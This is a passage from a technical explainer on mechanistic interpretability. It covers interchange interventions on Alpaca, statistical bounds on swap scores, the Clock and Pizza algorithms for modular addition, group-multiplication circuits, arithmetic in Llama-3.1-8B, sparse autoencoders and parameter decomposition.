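The boundary checks clearly did best. Their scores were high only at particular layers and tokens, while the other two hypotheses had middling scores everywhere. Around layer 10, the answers to the boundary checks were fully readable one or two tokens after the price, and the model later copied them to the last token. A successful swap needed only 5% to 10% of the hidden state's dimensions.

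(The 90% is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a state from which it answers better. Even on prompts that Alpaca got wrong, 71% of swaps gave the predicted output, so it probably used the same checks there and narrowly missed.)

Each score in the table is the best across many layers and tokens, and across three training runs, so all are probably somewhat too high. Tests on new prompts are more convincing. The researchers trained one rotation on prompts with the bounds $5.49 and $8.49, then used it unchanged with $2.51 and $5.51. Interchange accuracy was 94% on the original bounds and 95% on the new ones. Accuracy was 83% when they added irrelevant text before the instruction, and also 83% when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". In the "True" or "False" test, however, scores fell at the last token in the top few layers.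 There the swapped part was apparently already tied to the output words, another case of a swap that transfers the final answer.

As a control, Wu and colleagues ran the search on the first layer of a model with random weights. The best rotation they found scored 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). The same rotation scored 0% on new prompts.

The low scores for the bounds and the midpoint are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search covered only tokens from the price onwards and the bounds appear earlier in the prompt. Alpaca must have represented the bounds somewhere to compare the price with them. The results show that it doesn't carry them forward as a single unit for a later decision.

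### Reading a score between chance and 100%

The meaning of a score of 70% depends first on what an irrelevant swap would score. If the swapped activations have no effect, the output stays the same, which counts as a success whenever the decomposition predicts no change. In a test where it predicts no change for 80% of the pairs, an unused location scores 80%. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the score separately for pairs where the predicted output differs from the base's original output.

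The network's own errors usually lower the top of the scale. If the floor is the 50% from a random rotation and the ceiling is Alpaca's 85% accuracy, the hypothesis with both boundary checks scores 86% and covers the whole gap, since (86 − 50)/(85 − 50) is slightly more than 1. The hypotheses about the midpoint and the bounds cover 40% and 48% of the gap, respectively. These partial successes may well come from the boundary checks, because changing the bounds often changes whether a price falls within them.

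A partial score can also occur when the question is right but the location is incomplete. Suppose we claim that H1 alone holds the answer to "is x1 equal to x2?" and swap only that neuron. The network then gives the predicted verdict for 176 of the 256 pairs, or 68.75%. That score alone doesn't show whether the question is slightly wrong, the location is incomplete or the network is noisy.

### Sorting inputs by where the swaps work

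Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for a pattern in which swaps succeed and which fail. At a candidate location, they swap between all pairs in a sample of inputs that the network gets right. They draw a graph with one point per input and join two points if the swaps in both directions give the predicted output. They then search the graph for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. To check that the groups are not an accident of the sample, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

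Applied to H1 alone, the method sorts the parity network's inputs into a group of twelve, where x2 is not larger than x1, and a group of four, where it is. Every swap within the first group works, and every swap between the groups fails in at least one direction. The information missing from H1 must therefore involve x2 being larger than x1, which is exactly what H2 responds to.

The second group also shows how the method can mislead. All four of its inputs give the answer "different", so swaps within it should never change anything, and they would succeed even if H1 had no effect.

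Li and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to 99.7% accuracy at evaluating a logical formula about six tokens, t0 to t5. The formula is true if t2 differs from t4 and t0 differs from t5, or if t1 equals t3. They deliberately started with a crude hypothesis, that a certain early location held whether the whole formula was true, and got an interchange accuracy of about 78%.

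The inputs then fell into two groups. In one, at least one of the two "differs" conditions was false, so the verdict depended only on whether t1 equals t3. In the other, both conditions were true, so the verdict was always "true". The location apparently held the answer to "is t1 equal to t3?", which matches the verdict in the first group. A separate search for that answer found it in the same place. The researchers then applied the method to the "differs" part, which split again according to whether t2 differs from t4. The two passes recovered the structure "(A and B) or C", which distinguishes this network from one that computes the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

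The next test used a pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The prompt listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who had filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the name there. Only 24% of pairs were joined in the graph. The groups showed that the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but poorly for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by inspecting each position by hand. Swaps gave the predicted output 90% of the time among inputs selected by a simple rule based on position, and 98% of the time among inputs selected by a classifier that used the model's internal features.

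This experiment copied the whole hidden state at the last token, but it avoided the trivial result of transferring the source's own answer. The hypothesis predicts the name that occupies the source's position in the *base* prompt, which is a different name if the two prompts list their statements in different orders.

The third test looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state that holds the language spoken in a city. A search designed to isolate language from other facts, such as country and time zone, reached an interchange accuracy of only 14.3% on new pairs. The method found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with about 98% accuracy each. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English" whether or not the swapped part holds the language, so the 98% figure is weak evidence. The failures between languages are more informative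 and suggest that the search had not found a general representation of language.

Li and colleagues note that the method needs a task and a candidate hypothesis to start from. They mostly tested hypotheses with a single sub-question, and large groups may be harder to find when several sub-questions interact.

### How certain a score is

Most networks have far too many inputs to test every pair, so a score comes from a sample. Asiaee starts by requiring the researcher to state which inputs the claim covers and how the test chooses its swaps. The score is then an average over that population, and standard statistics apply. If the researcher fixes the number n of randomly chosen swaps in advance, the true score lies within

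√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points, so a measured 72% means roughly 68% to 76%.

Researchers often check the results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good. This makes the formula's margin too narrow, because a fluctuating score will sometimes look good by luck. One correction divides the allowed error probability δ among all possible stopping points, giving the n-th point a share of 6δ/(π²n²). This widens the margin after 1,000 swaps to 9.5 points.

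Asiaee recommends a more efficient method based on betting. For each possible true score m, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against m. After each swap, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(B − m),

where B is 1 if the swap gave the predicted output and 0 if not, and λ is a stake chosen before the result is known. If m is the true score, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rules out any m against which the gambler reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval. This stays valid however often the researcher looks. When nearly all swaps succeed, the interval also shrinks much faster.

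Asiaee tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits and on simplified versions that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped a random selection of the kept units between two images and compared the predictions of the full and simplified networks. For the best version with 256 units, the predictions agreed on 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A claim that two networks agree under swaps therefore means little without a description of the swaps.

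In the gentler test, the betting method needed 64 runs to establish agreement of at least 90% for that version, while the simple correction needed 1,141. In a test on GPT-2 small, circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads restored 95.9% to 97.2% of the model's preference for the right name. After 2,000 runs, the margin was about 7 points with the simple correction and about 0.5 with betting. In repeated trials that checked the results every ten runs, the betting intervals contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level requires.

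The method also lets a researcher focus on swaps that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so they still describe the original population. This did not save runs in Asiaee's direct comparison. Establishing that a poor simplification scored below 70% took a median of 88 runs with plain random sampling and 118 with sampling guided by earlier failures. Establishing that a good one scored at least 90% took a median of 1,217 and 3,800 runs, respectively. There were only five trials of each kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

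A researcher who tests many locations and reports the best should use a stricter threshold, for example δ divided by the number of locations. Swaps that reuse the same inputs need a separate correction because they are not independent. The 512 prompts in Li and colleagues' test on Gemma give 261,632 ordered pairs, but these provide far less evidence than the same number of separately drawn pairs would.

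These corrections can't fix a badly designed test. For example, if a researcher copied all four neurons of layer 1 in the parity network, the betting method would soon certify a score of at least 90% for the rival that pairs x1 with x3.

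## Tracing how the weights compute and use an answer

A successful swap shows that part of a hidden state works as the answer to a sub-question. It doesn't show how earlier layers compute that answer from the input, or how later layers turn it into an output. Circuit analysis tries to explain both by following the computation through the weights. Since the weights are the same for every input, the explanation also covers untested inputs, and anyone can check it by doing the arithmetic.

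In the parity network, for example, the weights make H1 + H2 equal |x1 − x2| for any inputs, and layer 2 receives only this sum from the two neurons.

When researchers use probing or swapping, they usually start with a question and look for where the network holds the answer. In reverse engineering, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, they start from the network instead, breaking it into parts, guessing what each part does and then testing the guesses. This can reveal sub-questions that nobody would have thought to ask. Arithmetic is a good test bed because we know the right answer for every input and several algorithms for computing it.

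### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network learned to answer nearly all the others correctly too. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network instead treats addition as rotation around a circle:

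1. It gives each number a an angle wa and stores the angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. It multiplies these values to get the angle of the sum, using two identities from trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
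3. It gives each candidate answer c a score that is highest when c has the same angle as the sum:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The network never needs to subtract 113, because adding 113 to a number rotates its angle by a whole number of full turns, which leaves the angle unchanged.

A clock face gives a smaller example, with 12 in place of 113 and k = 1. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The number 10 has an angle of 300°, so its cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.866. The number 5 has an angle of 150°, with −0.866 and 0.5. The identities give

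cosine of the sum = 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0
sine of the sum = (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which represents 3. The candidate 3 therefore scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.866 and 9 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so a little noise could push its score above the right answer's. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because a number close to the right answer on one circle is usually far from it on another. The network therefore answers five sub-questions of the form "what is the angle of a + b at this frequency?" and picks the c that best fits all five answers.

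The weights support this account most directly at the network's input and output. The weights that encode the input numbers have sizeable components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of them. The weights from the neurons to the output scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of the total size left over. Along those ten directions, the cosines and sines of w(a + b) explain 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activations.

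The account is less exact about the multiplication in the middle, which Nanda and colleagues mostly established by fitting formulas to activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation.

Ablations then tested whether the parts left out of the explanation matter. The table gives the network's loss, a penalty for assigning a low probability to the right answer. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

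| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything the account omits made the network slightly better. This is strong evidence for the account, because if it had missed an important step, the deletion should have made the network worse.

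### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks often add numbers by a method other than rotation. They trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. In another network, they fixed the attention so that it didn't depend on the input. This network also put its numbers on circles and answered correctly, but it couldn't use attention to help it multiply, as the first network had.

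The second network averages the two points instead. On the clock face, 10 and 5 lie at (0.5, −0.866) and (−0.866, 0.5), so their midpoint is (−0.183, −0.183). For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, the midpoint is (0.683, 0.683). Both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of the centre. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so the network only has to determine which line a midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices.

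To ignore which side of the centre the midpoint (x, y) is on, the network needs absolute values. These are easy to build from ReLU neurons, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). (The parity network compares a with b in the same way.) A simplified version of the calculation is

first coordinate = |x| − |y|
second coordinate = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

For 10 and 5 this gives (0, 0.259), and for 1 and 2 it gives (0, 0.966). Both point towards 90°, the position of 3, but one is much shorter. The two algorithms therefore assign different scores to a candidate answer c:

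Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm less confident when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other. On the clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, so the algorithm can't distinguish their sums, which are 2 and 0. Using several circles reduces the problem, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

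Both algorithms produce a point in the direction of a + b, so a probe for that direction or a swap could succeed in either network. To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues needed measurements for which the two formulas give different results.

| Measurement | Standard attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging the first and second input | 33% | 99% |
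| Share of the spread in correct-answer scores that remains among pairs with the same a − b | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy when only the three main circles remain | 100% | 91.4% |

The Pizza algorithm adds the two inputs first, so a small change to either one has the same effect, while the Clock multiplies them, so the effects generally differ. The second row follows from the extra factor, which depends on a − b. Using one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's full set of output scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

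Zhong and colleagues also varied how much attention depended on the input. As that dependence increased, networks of a given width switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher level of dependence. Some networks may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work. So a complete account of one network is weak evidence about how another works, even when both learned the same task.

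### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers can also disagree about a single network. In the best-known case, the network receives two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. One of the 120 possible shuffles always does. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine like this a group, and adding numbers modulo 113 is another example.

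Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer on this task and proposed that they multiply matrices. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each shuffle a, such that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The proposed algorithm looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate c the score

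tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ exactly undoes ab, the product is the identity matrix and the score reaches its maximum. With rotation matrices in place of shuffles, the same formula gives 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

The evidence was similar to that for modular addition. Scores from just two of the possible representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output. The weights that encode the shuffles used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, and 17 is the number of entries in a 4 × 4 matrix plus a 1 × 1 matrix. Deleting what the algorithm needs destroyed performance, unlike deleting the rest.

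Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron's input takes only a few distinct values. The simplest neurons track whether a shuffle is odd or even. In the next simplest kind, the value depends only on where the shuffle moves one card, so the neuron can help answer a sub-question like "does card 5 end up in place 1?"

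| Place j | Value if the first shuffle moves card 5 to place j | Value if the second shuffle moves the card in place j to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The neuron adds one value from each column. If the first shuffle moves card 5 to place 2 and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0 and card 5 ends up in place 1. If the second shuffle instead leaves the card in place 1 where it is, the sum is −2 + 4 = 2 and card 5 ends up elsewhere. Some mismatches give a negative sum, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. The answers for all 25 combinations of card and place identify the final shuffle. Mathematicians call the set of all shuffles that move a given card to a given place a coset, which explains the paper's title.

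Chughtai and colleagues had described a product of matrices, and Stander and colleagues a list of yes-or-no questions about cards, for the same kind of network. Both teams had supported their accounts with interventions. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; not the team that studied Alpaca) argue that each account describes a real property of the individual neurons but neither explains how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' account allows many choices of values and output weights, including some that would make the network perform badly.

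Wu and colleagues found that the matrices act on a small set of points. For the 4 × 4 matrices, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, one for each card, and a shuffle rearranges the points just as it rearranges the cards. Multiplying a point by a matrix therefore tracks where a card goes. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of points, and the sum over all 25 pairs is highest for the right answer.

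This account also explains why networks learn one of the group's two representations with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The smallest suitable set for the rarer representation has ten points instead of five, so it needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove that a network achieves at least a certain accuracy. Gross and colleagues introduced this approach earlier in 2024. The simplest way to prove this is to run the network on every input and count the right answers. For the shuffles, that means 14,400 pairs with 120 scores each. A good explanation should make most of this work unnecessary.

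The proof starts by building an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is above all the others. It then finds an upper limit on how much that gap could shrink in the real network, whose weights differ slightly from the ideal ones. For example, if the right answer's score is 3 points ahead in the idealised network and the gap can shrink by at most 2, the real network must also get that input right. The share of inputs that pass this check is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

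The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the proof measures the distance between the idealised network and the real one instead of assuming it is small. A wrong explanation will usually produce an idealised network that is far from the real one, which makes the guarantee useless, such as "at least 0%". A tight bound, one close to the true accuracy, is therefore evidence for the explanation if the proof takes less work than checking every input. Checking every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding, but to get a tight bound with less work, the proof has to use some regularity that the network really has.

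The parity network shows how an explanation can save work. We can check H1 + H2 on the four combinations of x1 and x2, H3 + H4 on the four combinations of x3 and x4, and the later layers on the four combinations of a and b. These twelve partial calculations replace sixteen complete ones. The rival explanation that pairs x1 with x3 doesn't save work in this way, because no part of layer 1 depends on just those two inputs.

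Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the shuffles and tried three proofs on each.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not given in the main comparison |
| Points moved by matrices | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The third proof was faster because its idealised network treats every pair of shuffles alike, so a single run shows that it is always right. The guarantees averaged 50.4%, but they were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks that failed did not fit the researchers' explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others a quantity that should have been the same for every pair varied. Among the 55 networks without these faults, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

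A 0% guarantee counts against an explanation much less than a tight guarantee counts for it. The coset account's observations were true of every network, but they left so many details open that the proof had to assume the worst about each one. A better translation of the informal explanation into a proof might have produced a better bound. Interventions had the opposite weakness in this case, because passing them was only weak evidence for the account. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, the results still pointed in the same direction. Failing those tests might, however, have been strong evidence against the account.

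These proofs cover networks with one hidden layer and a task with 14,400 inputs. A language model has far too many inputs to check, so a proof that didn't require checking them would be much more useful. But the available explanations of language models are much less exact.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text, alongside everything else, so there is less reason to expect them to use a tidy algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that they do arithmetic with many narrow heuristics. One heuristic might be a neuron that responds only when one of the numbers falls in a certain range, or when the result has a certain last digit. No single heuristic would solve the problem, but enough of them together could favour the right answer.

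Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found something closer to a general algorithm in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. For the August question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It doesn't use the Clock, even though it represents months on a circle.

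The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the inputs and the answer are stored at the last token. In all tasks, including ordinary addition, the inputs are combined in layer 18. They then swapped the stored answer between tasks. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer "February", and for months this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without a swap. For weekdays and hours too, at least 40% of swaps gave the predicted answer.

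Swaps in the other direction are more revealing, because the Clock and addition predict different results. The Clock would store only the month, so "three" and "fifteen" would look the same because both lead to March, while addition would keep the full total. When the researchers copied the stored answer from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model gave the total predicted by addition in over 60% of cases, including some answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114 for 14. It gave different totals for questions whose answer was the same month. The swap never made the model answer with a month.

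The same test helps locate errors. For example, the model answers incorrectly when asked for the month twenty months after October, where the correct total is 10 + 20 = 30. Across the month questions it got wrong, 63% of swaps into addition prompts produced the correct total. In those cases the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero lowered it only to 86%. Most of those errors were on sums of two large numbers, so the 28 probably don't include some neurons that help add large numbers.

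The 28 neurons form groups that work with circles, as in modular addition, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None has a period of 12 for months or 7 for weekdays. If the total is 14, the period-2 group indicates that it is even, and the period-5 group indicates that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The paper calls this base-10 addition, though it need not involve adding column by column and carrying. Each neuron in this model multiplies two readings of the hidden state. In 17 of the 28, for questions about months, weekdays or hours, one reading tracks the starting point and the other tracks the number of steps to add.

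Some of these neurons look like narrow heuristics when examined alone. For questions about hours, one reading in a period-5 neuron is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its other reading is active when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Only the swaps between tasks established that the neurons form an algorithm, by showing that together they produce a single total, which later layers use in the same way whether it came from months or from plain numbers.

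The evidence for a shared algorithm is incomplete. To steer the model towards a different total along the circles, the researchers had to make the signal ten times its usual size, which suggests that later layers also rely on something else. They did not work out how the model converts 14 to February. They also tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards. Other models might use a different method, and so might this one on questions such as "what month is four months before July?" Narrow heuristics may still explain much of the arithmetic that language models do.

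The circle of months also shows that it is risky to infer an algorithm from the shape of a representation. Probes could recover the circle at the token that names the month in every part of the model examined. At the last token, where the model does the addition, probes could not reliably find the circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had computed the total.

### Networks without a clean decomposition

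The lookup network from earlier, with one neuron for each stored input, shows what to expect when there are no sub-questions to find. Suppose a researcher believes the network compares x1 with x2, and that the four neurons for inputs where they differ hold the result.

| Test of "is x1 equal to x2?" | Parity network | Lookup network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible probe on layer 1 | 100% | 75% |
| Set the chosen neurons to 0 | Wrong on all eight inputs where x1 and x2 differ | Wrong on four of those eight |
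| Swap the chosen neurons between inputs | 256 of 256 as predicted | 144 of 256 as predicted |
| Trace the weights | The chosen neurons receive only x1 and x2 | Every neuron receives all four inputs |

The usual ways of improving a hypothesis would not help much with the lookup network, though its nonzero results could be mistaken for signs of a nearly correct decomposition. Asking a finer question or choosing a different group of neurons only adds special cases, until the description is a list of the eight stored inputs. A proof based on that description would save no work, because it would have to check the inputs one by one.

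Networks can pass through this state during training. The modular-addition network answered its training examples perfectly long before it could answer new ones, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked this change by removing the five key frequencies from the output scores at different points in training. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised its examples and did not use those frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing them increasingly hurt performance on the training examples, although the intact network's performance on new examples hardly changed. The network was then partly a lookup table and partly an algorithm. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, it lost the memorised answers and began to answer new examples correctly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a later explanation in which the two solutions compete and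 the penalty on large weights favours the more efficient one.

Weak results can also mean that the network uses a clean algorithm that nobody has thought of. This might be true of the networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no circles. Researchers may still be able to tell whether two such networks use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's hidden states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If not, the two networks get a score close to 1, which suggests that they use the same algorithm.

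Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built each network to use one of six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of networks that used the same method scored high, while pairs with one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, so the score seems to reflect partial similarity too. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models resembled particular GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

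## Finding sub-questions that nobody has guessed

Probing, ablation and swapping test questions that someone has already thought of. Inspecting the weights by hand can reveal unexpected ones, such as the angles in the modular-addition network, but it is far too slow for a large language model. Newer methods search for candidate questions automatically. Some split up the hidden states or the weights, and others translate hidden states into words.

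### Splitting hidden states into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It computes

f = ReLU(Eh + e)
ĥ = Df + d,

where each number in f is the activation of one feature, each column of D is that feature's direction, and ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state. Training adjusts E, e, D and d to reduce

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f1 + f2 + …).

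The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The list can contain far more features than the hidden state has numbers. Nobody has to supply labels or questions.

Four features, one for each neuron, are enough to rebuild every hidden state in layer 1 of the parity network exactly, with an average of one active feature per input. But a list of eight features scores better because it lowers that average to 0.75. It has one feature for each hidden state other than all zeros, such as "x1 is larger than x2, and x3 equals x4". Researchers call this feature splitting. The penalty has favoured something closer to a lookup table rather than the network's real parts. Neither list contains "do x1 and x2 differ?", because the autoencoder is applied only to layer 1, and layer 2 merges H1 with H2.

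A transcoder has a similar design and penalty, but it predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. Three features can stand in for layer 2 of the parity network:

| Feature | When it is active | What it adds to the prediction for layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a − b) | Only the left pair differs | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| ReLU(b − a) | Only the right pair differs | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
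| ReLU(a + b − 1) | Both pairs differ | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

These features predict layer 2 correctly on all sixteen inputs, and they ignore which of x1 and x2 is larger, as the network does.

An attribution graph links features across layers for one prompt. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

activation of s × slope of t with respect to s,

where the slope is how much t changes per unit of change in s. On the input 1, 0, 0, 1, H1 and H4 each contribute 1 to the third feature, which subtracts 1 and so has an activation of 1. It then contributes −1.98 to the output. The graph therefore attributes the "yes" to both pairs differing. On 1, 0, 1, 1, the third feature is inactive and H1 acts through the first feature instead. Each graph covers a single input, so a general claim needs many of them. In language models, the best-known graphs contain facts that the model never writes out,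 such as the state that links a city to a state capital.

Replacing part of a model with features loses a lot of its behaviour. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note that neither sparse features nor transcoders are yet fully faithful to the network's mechanisms. They cite an experiment in which a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training compute. People who build attribution graphs usually add an "error" term for whatever the features miss, which makes the totals correct but leaves the missing part unexplained.

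A transcoder can also match a network on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. On 7, 7, 3, 5, where a = 0 and b = 2, the three features predict 0, 2, 1, 3 for layer 2, but the true values are 0, 2, 0, 2. The predicted values give an output of −1.96, which means "yes", but the network's actual output is 0.02, which means "no".

Features also come without labels, so researchers or a language model usually choose one by looking at the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. H1 is active on the four inputs that begin 1, 0. The labels "x1 is 1", "x2 is 0" and "x1 is larger than x2" all fit those inputs, and only inputs on which H1 is inactive, such as those beginning 1, 1 or 0, 0, can show that the first two are wrong. Intruder detection, a common check, tests whether a language model can pick out an input that doesn't activate the feature from a group of inputs that do. A good score shows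 that the activating inputs have something in common, but not that the label describes it correctly.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up the network itself. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which researchers introduced in January 2025, looks for components that meet three criteria:

- *Faithfulness:* the components add up to the network's original weights.
- *Minimality:* any one input requires as few components as possible.
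- *Simplicity:* each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

We can apply these to layer 1 of the parity network. Its weights, with one row per neuron and one column per input, are

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| H2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| H4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The top two rows use only the difference x1 − x2, and the bottom two use only x3 − x4. The matrix is therefore the sum of two rank-one matrices, each of which computes a single number from the input and writes it along a single direction. If x1 equals x2, the first matrix computes 0, so deleting it changes nothing. Each matrix matters on eight of the sixteen inputs, so an input needs one matrix on average.

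Other splits also add up to the original weights, so they are equally faithful. For example, one matrix could read (x1 − x2) + (x3 − x4) and the other (x1 − x2) − (x3 − x4), but the average input then needs 1.25 of these matrices. Minimality therefore favours the first split, whose two parts compute the answers to the network's two sub-questions. In this case, the criteria recover the right decomposition without anyone having to guess the sub-questions.

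The 2025 method was too expensive for language models because every component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, known as subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the company Goodfire, built on this with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD):

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, plus a remainder that training keeps small.
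2. Train a second network to predict the importance g of each subcomponent at each token position, from 0 (not necessary) to 1 (essential).
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and penalise any change in the model's output. Subcomponents with an importance of 1 stay intact, while the others may shrink or disappear.
4. Do the same with the multipliers that a search finds most damaging.
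5. Penalise the total importance, and add an extra penalty for subcomponents that matter on many inputs.

Step 4 is the main change from the previous version. Suppose two subcomponents cancel each other out on some input. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that deletes all the "unnecessary" parts together might discard both. But deleting only one would change the output, so VPD has to treat both as important. The same requirement discourages feature splitting, because a narrow subcomponent marked as unimportant on most inputs must not disrupt the output when it is switched on for those inputs.

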